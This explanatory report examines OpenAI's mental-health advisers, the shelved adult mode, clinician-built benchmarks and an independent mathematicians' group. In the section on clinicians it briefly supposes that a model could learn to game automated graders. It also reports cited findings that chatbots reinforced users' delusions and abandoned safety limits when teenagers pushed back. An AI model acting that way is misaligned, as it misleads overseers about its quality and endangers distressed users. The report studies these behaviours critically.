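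A second feature, Trusted Contact, lets adult users choose someone to be notified if the user may need support. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said in February that the company was working closely with experts from the council and the Global Physician Network, its larger pool of clinicians, as it prepared to introduce the feature. OpenAI later said that a trained person reviews every notification before it goes out, and that the company tries to complete the review in under an hour.

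Trusted Contact could help people like the 29-year-old woman, whom parental controls would not have covered. But the user must choose a contact in advance, and some of the people at greatest risk may have nobody to choose or may not want anyone to know.

The council's contribution to the feature is hard to isolate. OpenAI says the council "informed" the work, but it says the same about the physicians' network and also credits the American Psychological Association (APA) and specialist mental health organisations. OpenAI had listed connections to trusted contacts among its priorities in late August 2025, before it formally established the council. A future member may have suggested the idea during the informal consultations, or the members may only have commented on details after OpenAI had decided to build the feature.

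### The missing suicide-prevention specialist

Critics quickly noticed that none of the eight members specialised in suicide prevention. ICT&health, drawing on a report by the technology site Ars Technica, called the omission striking given the lawsuit. The month before, more than 40 experts had called for people with experience in suicide prevention to be involved.

Some members of the council understood mental illness, including Mohr, who had spent much of his career on depression and anxiety. But suicide prevention has its own methods, and an expert on teenagers and social media may not know them well.

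The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, gives examples of these methods in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*. It wants chatbots to refuse to discuss means of self-harm even in role-play, guide a person in distress through a safety plan, and connect them with a crisis service. It also wants a follow-up message one to three days later, modelled on an approach that has been shown to reduce suicide attempts. The foundation says safeguards should not weaken during long conversations and should become stricter late at night.

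OpenAI might also have been less comfortable with a specialist adviser who held these views. The Jed Foundation argues that nobody under 18 should have access to an emotionally responsive chatbot, and that independent auditors should examine companies' safeguards. It also wants companies to publish how often they block suicide-related requests and how often users reach a crisis line. There is no evidence that OpenAI left out suicide-prevention experts to avoid such demands.

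OpenAI replied that it also took advice from policymakers and from the Global Physician Network, whose members include specialists in crisis intervention and help to shape and test ChatGPT's responses. This division of labour is reasonable if the clinicians deal with emergencies while the council considers well-being more broadly. OpenAI also consulted suicide prevention organisations when it developed Trusted Contact.

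The answer only partly addresses the criticism, because OpenAI had asked the council to help set priorities. At that stage, a suicide-prevention specialist could have argued for putting more engineers on crisis detection and fewer on features meant to enrich users' lives. Clinicians who test a finished model's responses may not get the chance to make that argument. By June 2026, OpenAI had not added a suicide-prevention specialist to its published list of members.

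### Two members leave the list

By June 2026, OpenAI's page no longer listed Johansen and Przybylski. The page kept its original date of 14 October 2025 and introduced the remaining six members as the "initial group", so a reader who had not seen the earlier coverage would have thought the council began with six.

Johansen had become an OpenAI employee by 6 August 2026. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quotes her as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. She probably left the council because she took this job, since council members are supposed to be outside experts. The date of her appointment is not public, so she may have moved directly between the roles or left the council first.

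Johansen's new job makes her responsible for some of the subjects she had advised on, and she may now be one of the people who receive the council's advice. That could help the remaining members, because she knows them and understands their work. But the council lost an independent member when she left, and advisers who want a similar job now have an example to follow. Friedman at Meta and Korinek at Anthropic made comparable moves.

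Przybylski probably left the list of members in the first half of 2026. Georgia Tech still described the council as having eight members in December 2025, although it may have been repeating the number from the launch. No public evidence shows whether he resigned, finished an agreed term or was asked to leave, or connects his departure to a disagreement with OpenAI.

The council continued. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a November 2026 research paper on the risks of AI companions, states that De Choudhury serves on it.

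OpenAI's work with the APA nevertheless overlaps with the council's remit. The two organisations plan to study how AI can support young people in distress and to produce guidance for parents, clinicians and school psychologists. They also intend to consult teenagers and families, who are not represented on the council. OpenAI did not mention the council when it announced this work in August. As an adviser, the APA has the advantage of being a large professional body that can publish its own views and does not owe its standing to OpenAI.

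### Pay, confidentiality and publication

OpenAI's announcements do not cover whether council members are paid, how long they serve or how the company can remove them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* lists De Choudhury's council seat as a conflict of interest, but this does not show whether the seat is paid, because researchers often disclose unpaid positions too. The paper also acknowledges a research award from Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Academics who study AI often have ties to several companies, and disclosure helps readers judge those ties.

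The members' confidentiality obligations are not public. Members probably have some, because a company would rarely discuss unreleased products without them. Ross's comments to the press suggest that members can still criticize OpenAI in general. It is unclear whether they could reveal that the company had rejected their advice on a particular feature.

The council is not known to have published any recommendations, minutes or reports of its own. OpenAI has summarized the council's contributions in posts about parental controls and Trusted Contact, but these posts include no advice that the company rejected.

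Lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health might lead OpenAI to keep even helpful advice from the council private. By February 2026 a court had combined a number of these cases into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. If the council had warned OpenAI in writing about a danger that later harmed someone, those lawyers would want to see the warning. OpenAI could still publish general principles, such as the council's definition of a healthy interaction with AI.

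The council's best-known advice became public through a report in The Wall Street Journal. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, members unanimously objected in January 2026 when OpenAI briefed them on adult mode, its plan to let verified adults have sexual text conversations with ChatGPT.

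## The well-being council's opposition to sexual content in ChatGPT

Adult mode is the clearest public test of a council's influence, because OpenAI wanted the product and its advisers reportedly all opposed it. In January 2026 OpenAI told them it would go ahead anyway, and about two months later it put the plan on hold. OpenAI had several other reasons to stop and has never publicly credited the advisers, so it is unclear how much their opposition mattered.

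### Altman's announcement in October 2025

On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council's members, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults". He said OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. Altman expected to release the feature that December.

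The two announcements were hard to reconcile. OpenAI had just introduced eight experts to help it define a healthy conversation with ChatGPT, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling the public that the serious problems were under control. The council had first met the week before, but it is unclear whether anyone mentioned adult mode, and the staff present may not have known that an announcement was coming. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) reported, citing several unnamed people, that Altman had not planned the remark and that it surprised OpenAI's press team.

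Critics of the plan soon included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Fortune (2025). He compared the policy to film ratings, which keep children out of some screenings but admit adults. He wrote that OpenAI would still refuse requests that could harm other people and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

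Altman had a reasonable case, since written erotica is legal and widely read, and a company that refuses to produce it makes a moral choice for hundreds of millions of adults. The comparison with films is weaker, because a film is the same for every viewer and ends after two hours, whereas ChatGPT responds to the user and can remember earlier conversations. Altman also had a commercial motive, as The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder, that he had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

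### The meeting in January 2026

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January its executives briefed the council on the plan. Nearly everything publicly known about the meeting comes from one Wall Street Journal article, published in mid-March and based on unnamed sources. Many outlets repeated the Journal's story without independently confirming it.

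The members reportedly argued that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways past the age check. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the Journal described the members as "furious".

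These concerns need different remedies. A perfect age check would keep out a 15-year-old but would not protect a lonely 40-year-old man who was starting to prefer ChatGPT to other people. For him, OpenAI would have to change how the chatbot behaves in intimate conversations, or not offer them.

The council's warning about minors needed little proof, since teenagers have long found ways around age limits, but its warning about dependence was more speculative. The deaths that the member mentioned followed attachments to a chatbot that did not yet offer erotica. Sexual conversation could plausibly deepen such attachments, but this has not been established. About one in five American adults have already chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partnership, according to Brigham Young University research cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*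 (2026).

OpenAI reportedly told the council that it would proceed. Summaries of the Journal's article differ slightly on the order of events. The Decoder reports that the company had already said it would go ahead despite the members' concerns, while Keegan writes that the members objected after learning of the decision. In both versions, OpenAI had made the decision before bringing it to the council. None of the accounts includes OpenAI's reasons for rejecting the members' advice.

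The meaning of "unanimous" is similarly uncertain. The Decoder mentions a vote, whereas Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says only that the eight members were united in their warnings. Without minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether all eight attended or whether anyone counted votes.

By March OpenAI had decided that the product would produce only text, which a spokeswoman described to the Journal as "smut rather than pornography", and would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. The restriction to text would stop people from using ChatGPT to make fake sexual images of real people, as users of xAI's chatbot Grok had done. It would do less to prevent dependence, because people can become very attached to someone they know only through writing. No public evidence connects either measure to the council.

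### How many minors might have got through

OpenAI planned to rely on age prediction, software that estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are over 18. It began introducing the software worldwide in January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI's policy is to give the person the under-18 version, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*.

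The Journal's sources said that the system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. The article also put the number of people under 18 who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. Multiplying the two gives the scale of the problem:

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

On these figures, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults in a typical week. The result depends on several assumptions:

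- The 12 percent rate holds for all of ChatGPT's users under 18. OpenAI has not published how it measured the rate or on whom.
- The rate had not improved by the time of the launch.
- The figure of 100 million is accurate, which is hard to know because some minors lie about their age.
- Anyone the system classed as an adult could use adult mode. If OpenAI had also demanded an identity document, far fewer minors would have got in.

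The 12 million figure counts minors who could have opened adult mode, though many would never have tried. If one in ten had, the number would be 1.2 million. But the calculation leaves out minors who borrow a parent's account, the kind of evasion the council worried about.

OpenAI could not easily have solved this by making the system stricter. It had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so if 100 million were minors, about 800 million were adults. If the system had classified all those adults correctly, the 12 million misclassified minors would have made up only about 1.5 percent of the users it treated as adults. A stricter system would catch more of these minors but also mistake more adults for minors. Each additional 1 percent of adults misclassified would be another 8 million people who had to prove their age or go without the feature.

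OpenAI told the Journal that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Both statements may be true, but ChatGPT has so many users that even a typical error rate affects a very large number of people.

Correctly identifying minors also helps only if the protections for them work. In October 2026, a watchdog group found that some guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended and called the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

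### From a delay to an indefinite hold

OpenAI postponed adult mode again in early March 2026, before the Journal's article appeared. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* credits the news to Alex Heath's publication Sources. A spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal. The spokesperson added that the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

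The statement gave no new date, and some outlets called the delay indefinite. According to Tangermann, however, the Journal reported in mid-March that OpenAI hoped to launch in about a month. If so, OpenAI had kept the plan despite the council's objection and the latest delay.

On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature, known inside the company as "Citron mode", with no planned release date. A spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that it was "on hold" (Business Today, 2026), and people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had debated whether to scrap it altogether. The company told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before deciding what to do with the product. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that it had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI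 shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

OpenAI did not describe the plan as dropped or abandoned, although several headlines did. By 6 September 2026 the company had not set a launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have announced a launch since then, or to have published the results of its promised research.

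### Why OpenAI stopped

The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave on 26 March. Members had warned about emotional dependence in January, and OpenAI now said it needed to study emotional attachments first. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported that part of the explanation was the lack of empirical evidence about these effects. If OpenAI had been worried only about minors, it could have waited for its age check to improve and would not have needed this research.

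But OpenAI's own employees had raised the same concern. According to the Journal, they warned about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the risk of erotic chats displacing real relationships. Some also doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Employees had more chances than the council to press these points, since they worked with the decision-makers every day and had to build the feature. They may have cited the council's objection when they did so, which would have given it an influence that outsiders could not see.

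Investors objected instead that adult mode could damage OpenAI's reputation and would bring in too little money to justify the risk. In their summaries of the Financial Times article, Sriram (for Reuters) and AFP both said that employees and investors had raised concerns. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) added the advisers, possibly by combining the Financial Times article with the Journal's earlier one.

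Product priorities probably explain much of the timing. OpenAI announced the end of its video app, Sora, in the same week, and Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) read both decisions as part of a move away from risky consumer features and towards business customers, for whom OpenAI was competing with Anthropic. Product priorities were also the first reason OpenAI gave in early March, when, according to The Decoder, it cited internal concerns and technical challenges as well. But product priorities don't fully explain the decision, because a company that was merely short of engineers could have postponed the launch without promising research into whether the product was harmful.

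The technical problems made adult mode more work to build as well as riskier. Besides the errors in age prediction, OpenAI reportedly had trouble training models to write erotica after training them to avoid it. It also had to make the models refuse scenarios involving children or a lack of consent. Each of these problems would have strengthened the case for assigning engineers to other projects.

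When Altman made his announcement, the parents of the 16-year-old had already sued and the Federal Trade Commission had opened its inquiry into chatbots. Neither deterred him, so they cannot explain the reversal on their own. Pressure grew over the following months, as more families sued and xAI faced worldwide condemnation over Grok's sexual images. OpenAI has not named litigation as a reason, but a company being sued would be unlikely to say so if it were.

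OpenAI's decision probably had more than one cause. By late March, adult mode had become harder to build and riskier for the company's reputation than Altman seems to have expected, and OpenAI was looking for projects to cut. The council's objection probably added to the perceived risk, but its effect on the decision is not documented, and OpenAI might well have made the same decision without it.

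Better evidence could change that assessment. Some of it may emerge from the lawsuits against OpenAI, if courts order the company to hand over internal documents.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The council's objection | Internal messages from before the Journal's article in which executives cite the advisers as a reason to wait |
| Errors in the age check | A maximum error rate that OpenAI required before launch, or a launch soon after the rate fell |
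| Staff dissent | Records of employees refusing the work, or of executives changing the plan after staff complained |
| Product priorities | Engineers moved to other projects before executives discussed the risks, or a later launch without the promised research |
| Press and legal pressure | Legal advice or discussions among directors in the days after the Journal's article |

### What the leak did

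The private objection in January had little visible effect. OpenAI kept working on the feature, and its spokesperson's statement about the delay in early March did not mention the advisers, emotional dependence or the age check. OpenAI reportedly acknowledged internal concerns, but no account of its remarks links those concerns to the council.

The Journal's article made it much harder to launch the product quietly. OpenAI would now have been publicly overruling experts it had chosen and presented as a sign of its care for users. Their warning might also have helped a future plaintiff argue that the company knew of the danger. The phrase about a suicide coach was memorable, so journalists repeated it when OpenAI shelved the plan, as in the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode*.

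The dates are consistent with the leak having affected OpenAI's plans. In mid-March OpenAI was reportedly about a month from launch, and within two weeks it had no launch date. The leak cannot explain the early March delay unless OpenAI already knew the Journal was working on the story. The same article revealed the 12 percent error rate, which may have alarmed investors and parents more than the council's opinion did. The effects of the two revelations are almost impossible to separate.

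The Journal's source for the meeting is not public. It could have been a council member, but employees who opposed adult mode also had a motive. No member appears to have confirmed the account under their own name, criticised the plan publicly or resigned in protest. Two members later left OpenAI's list. Sara Johansen joined the company's staff, which suggests she did not leave on bad terms, and no public information connects Andrew Przybylski's departure to adult mode.

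Council members also kept working with OpenAI on Trusted Contact between the January meeting and the leak, according to OpenAI. They may have decided they could do more good by staying, and they would have lost their influence on features like Trusted Contact if they had resigned over adult mode.

The leak may also make the council's work harder. OpenAI now has a reason to tell its advisers less about controversial products, or tell them later, and members may be more guarded if they expect their remarks to reach the press. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing the council's main objections and its own replies, which would leave less to leak.

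## Clinicians who write and grade tests for OpenAI

OpenAI also takes advice from a much larger group of clinicians, who write and grade answers to difficult messages. The company uses their judgments to train ChatGPT and test new models. Their influence is easier to measure than that of the well-being council, which objected to adult mode. However, the clinicians mostly work on questions OpenAI has already chosen.

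### The Global Physician Network

In October 2025 OpenAI's Global Physician Network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The network probably overlaps with the group that built HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reported that 262 physicians, also from 60 countries, worked on HealthBench.

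According to OpenAI, a subgroup of the network with members from psychiatry, psychology, paediatrics and crisis intervention works on mental health and helps shape the company's policies. More than 170 of the network's clinicians contributed to mental health research in the months before October 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was working with more than 260 mental health experts, some of whom may be outside the network.

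OpenAI has not disclosed how it recruits these clinicians, whether it pays them or how it ends the arrangement. Pay would be normal for such work, but readers would want to know whether a clinician's income depends on the company whose model they are grading. By contrast, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to teenagers, reports that seven of its 12 clinicians answered an open advertisement, which drew more than 100 applications, and were chosen after a paid trial.

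### From a clinician's judgment to a model's answer

OpenAI first identifies the harms that might arise in a type of conversation, such as one with a user who shows signs of mania. It then writes a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, to the answers it does and does not want. Outside experts review these definitions.

Some clinicians write ideal answers to test messages, and others analyse the model's answers or rate the safety of answers from several models. OpenAI's count of 170 also includes people who gave only general guidance, so the number who graded answers may be much smaller.

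Experts also write scoring criteria for benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers can run on any model, and give each criterion a weight. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test of responses to suicide and self-harm built at the data company Scale AI, describes a simple version of this method. A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

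For example, a clinician might give 10 points for asking whether the user is in immediate danger, 6 for naming a local crisis line and 4 for not lecturing. A reply that asks about danger and doesn't lecture, but omits the crisis line, would score 14 out of 20, or 70 percent.

Clinicians cannot read thousands of answers every time a company changes its model, so AI models usually apply the criteria. In DistressBench, a panel of three AI judges agreed with individual clinicians slightly more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. Rein and colleagues caution that a majority of three judges evens out individual errors, so the closer agreement does not necessarily mean the AI panel was more expert.

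OpenAI then trains the model further to bring its answers closer to the taxonomy, and reruns the tests. After release, it estimates how often the model still falls short in real conversations. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. A clinician's judgment can therefore affect models that OpenAI builds much later.

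Because OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to measure it, the model could learn to produce whatever the automated graders reward without becoming much more helpful. Clinicians who read the answers themselves provide a partial check on this.

### The results of October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The well-being council held its first formal session a few days later.

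OpenAI measured the change in three ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones, including GPT-4o. Automated graders scored the new model and the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type. The company also used live traffic to estimate the change since August.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard, August and October GPT-5, automated test | Estimated fall in substandard answers in live traffic |
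|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. On emotional reliance, the automated test implies that substandard answers fell from 50 percent to 3 percent, a reduction of 94 percent, while the clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesired answers. The comparison is inexact because the two evaluations used different older models and may have used different conversations. The clinicians' figures are still probably the safer guide to how much the answers improved, because they depend less on an automated reading of OpenAI's own rules.

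OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so these error rates do not apply to ordinary use. The live estimates can be inaccurate because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in every million. If its software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of all other messages, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for those 500 messages.

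OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share has not changed, it amounts to at least 1.5 million people a week, because a billion or more people used ChatGPT by September 2026.

The 65 to 80 percent reductions also reflect the whole update, so they don't isolate the clinicians' contribution. OpenAI's engineers retrained the model, and the company sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and expanded access to crisis lines. It published no comparison with a model trained without the clinicians' help. The clinicians' influence is still better documented than the council's, because OpenAI describes specific work that fed into the model and reports results for the finished product.

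An outside evaluation supports the claim that models improved. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published tests of 77 model variants from several companies, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o and two older models from Anthropic and Google reinforced users' delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2 to 36 percent. They almost never encouraged suicide, though they would still help with creative writing that might be about the user's own death. Other companies' models improved too, so the work of OpenAI's clinicians cannot explain the whole trend.

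### How often the experts agreed

Pairs of clinicians grading for OpenAI reached the same verdict on 71 to 77 percent of answers. They were deciding only whether an answer was desirable or undesirable, so they would often have agreed by luck. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

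OpenAI called its clinicians' reliability "fair". Their observed agreement was 74 percent, but some agreement would occur by chance. Kappa adjusts for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. If the clinicians approved of half the answers, they would agree by chance 50 percent of the time, and kappa would be 0.48. If they approved of 80 percent, chance agreement would be 68 percent, and kappa would be 0.19.

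Clinicians may agree more when the questions are more specific. In DistressBench, clinicians judged one narrow criterion at a time and reached a kappa of 0.64. They agreed least on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress, because the instructions were unclear about whether the reply had to name the distress or could recognise it in other ways.

Clinicians would still disagree about some responses even with perfect instructions. One psychiatrist may want ChatGPT to mention a crisis line at the first dark remark, while another may fear that this will end the conversation. OpenAI has to choose between these approaches when it trains the model, so it keeps some control over what counts as good clinical judgment even when every grader is a clinician.

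### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI released a public benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that earlier tests focused on emergencies and neglected more common conversations, such as those about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) identified 610 conversations relevant to mental health among the 5,000 in HealthBench, an earlier benchmark.

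MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief. The simulated users include teenagers, adults and caregivers, and their situations range from non-urgent to emergency. Experts from 22 countries helped write 5,262 weighted criteria, an average of just over four per conversation. DistressBench has nearly ten criteria per conversation, which allows more detailed grading of each reply, but it covers only suicide and self-harm, and only in English.

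OpenAI now uses the benchmark when it releases models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report OpenAI published two weeks later, includes it, as does *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. A poor score would not necessarily stop a release, because the experts who wrote the criteria have no say in that decision.

The main limitation is that MentalHealthBench scores a single reply to a fixed conversation, as Mock and colleagues point out. A model that correctly refuses to diagnose a teenager would pass even if it gave in when asked again. In their own tests of 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points after the teenager pushed back. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager greatly reduced emotional dependence, but they still failed to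 respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 percent of the time. No real adolescents checked whether the simulated messages were realistic.

DistressBench found another problem that appears only in tests that require action. Across 25 models, 35.3 percent of replies that fully recognised a crisis still missed at least one recommended step towards help. Most of these conversations did include some way to reach another person, so the missing step was often a more specific service or safety measure.

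OpenAI supplements MentalHealthBench with tests in which simulated users keep talking and try to draw out bad answers. Both of its October 2026 safety reports include these tests. They can catch failures that don't appear in a single reply, but even a long simulation provides little evidence about someone who talks to ChatGPT every night for a year.

Publishing the benchmark gives the experts influence beyond OpenAI. *HealthBench-Psych* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported HealthBench results. If rivals adopt MentalHealthBench too, the experts' criteria will affect how those companies judge their models. Publication also lets outsiders challenge the criteria, which they could not do if the experts only gave private advice.

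### The American Psychological Association

OpenAI's partnership with the American Psychological Association (APA), announced on 6 August 2026, concerns young people and the adults around them. Earlier that year, the two organisations held a meeting of clinicians, researchers, educators and youth representatives to discuss where young people lacked support and whether AI could help them find it.

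Their planned guidance would help parents judge when an adult should step in, and help clinicians and school psychologists intervene when a young person relies too heavily on a chatbot. The APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, wants psychological research to reach "the people building these systems". OpenAI says the work could lead to stronger safeguards.

Through the partnership, OpenAI could learn about harms that its tests miss. For example, a school psychologist may notice that a student has stopped seeing friends, even though each of the student's conversations with ChatGPT looks harmless by itself. However, in its announcement, OpenAI set no deadlines and did not promise to change ChatGPT in response to what the APA learned. The announcement also did not cover money or the APA's right to publish findings that embarrass the company.

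Besides the APA's work with OpenAI, experts from the association helped Transluce define the behaviours in its independent evaluation, which tested OpenAI's models against those of its competitors.

### What the clinicians are not asked

The clinicians have some freedom within their task, since they help decide what a good answer is by writing criteria and setting weights. Some also advise on design. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists from the network about safety summaries, which carry relevant warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones. They advised on when ChatGPT should create a summary and how long it should take the information into account.

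OpenAI chose the three areas for the October 2025 update and then asked clinicians to confirm the choice. The scoring method further restricts clinicians because every criterion is about a reply. A clinician who shared the Jed Foundation's view that nobody under 18 should use an emotionally responsive chatbot could not express it by scoring one answer lower than another.

Good test results can help justify a product that the graders were never asked about. When Sam Altman announced adult mode, eleven days after the October update, he relied on the claim that the serious mental health problems were under control. He may have been thinking of the improvements the clinicians had helped make. The results OpenAI published two weeks later did not cover sexual conversations.

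OpenAI had briefed the council on its plan for adult mode, so the council could object to the plan as a whole, but it had no test result that executives would have to explain away. OpenAI has since promised research on emotional attachment, and clinicians in the network could help by writing and grading test conversations. Those tests would show how the model responds to an attached user, but researchers would have to follow real people over time to find out whether the attachment damages their other relationships.

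## The independent mathematicians' group formed in place of an OpenAI board

OpenAI picked the members of its well-being council and set the questions its clinicians answer. When it looked in September 2026 for mathematicians to advise it, those it approached helped set up their own group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI published detailed recommendations eight days after announcing its formation, and outsiders can compare them with what AI companies have released since.

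### The results that alarmed mathematicians

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a new internal model. By early September the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. On 21 September OpenAI wrote that the model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

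The way OpenAI reached the Navier–Stokes result also caused a dispute. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, quoted the company's account in *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026). OpenAI wrote that it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later realised concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem for a year with some help from AI. OpenAI then devoted resources to it that Woit estimated at $10 million or more, which very few mathematicians could match.

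On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a protest. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that it came about a week after the Navier–Stokes result. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it.

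The signatories argued that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value them mainly for the ideas that come from solving them. In the past, a solution reliably meant that somebody had found a new method. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can now announce the answer without any of this happening, and the signatories feared that a flood of such answers would leave the field with fewer ideas to develop. They also complained that companies rushed to announce results and failed to cite earlier work, which raised questions of plagiarism.

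The protest's signatories accepted that AI could speed up real understanding, and they did not call for a halt to AI in mathematics. They wrote that the outcome would depend largely on the people who control the technology.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argued that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. A community of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody could understand the proofs, but it doesn't address who would do this work or pay for it.

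### How the group formed

Hairer, who signed the protest and later joined AGMAI, wrote that the group began with OpenAI's response to the protest. The company approached several mathematicians about creating an external advisory board. There are two accounts of what the mathematicians decided.

AGMAI's members wrote in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, that those approached had created an independent group "in agreement with OpenAI". Melanie Matchett Wood, a member who teaches at Harvard, was blunter the same day. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), the mathematicians declined OpenAI's board and organised independently. "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," she said.

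Both accounts can be true, because the mathematicians may have turned down the board and OpenAI may then have agreed to consult an outside group. The mathematicians could publish advice without OpenAI's permission, but they probably needed its cooperation to learn anything about its unreleased results.

Some mathematicians, including a member of AGMAI, described the process as confusing, according to InternetUA's summary of a report in The Verge. The day after the launch, Hairer published an account to correct what he called "a torrent of misinformation". He wrote that OpenAI had not contacted every member and that only the nine took part in their discussions.

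OpenAI still benefited from the arrangement, because it could announce on the day AGMAI launched that it was working with an independent group.

### Who the members are and how they work

The nine members are François Charles of the École normale supérieure in Paris, Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge, Martin Hairer of EPFL and Imperial College London, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, and Wood.

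The members held different views of the protest. Hairer was among the first 25 signatories, while Gowers had explained publicly why he did not sign. But all nine work at well-known research institutions in western Europe or the United States, and the group has no student members, although the protest was partly about how students learn to do research. Hairer conceded that the nine were not a representative sample of mathematicians.

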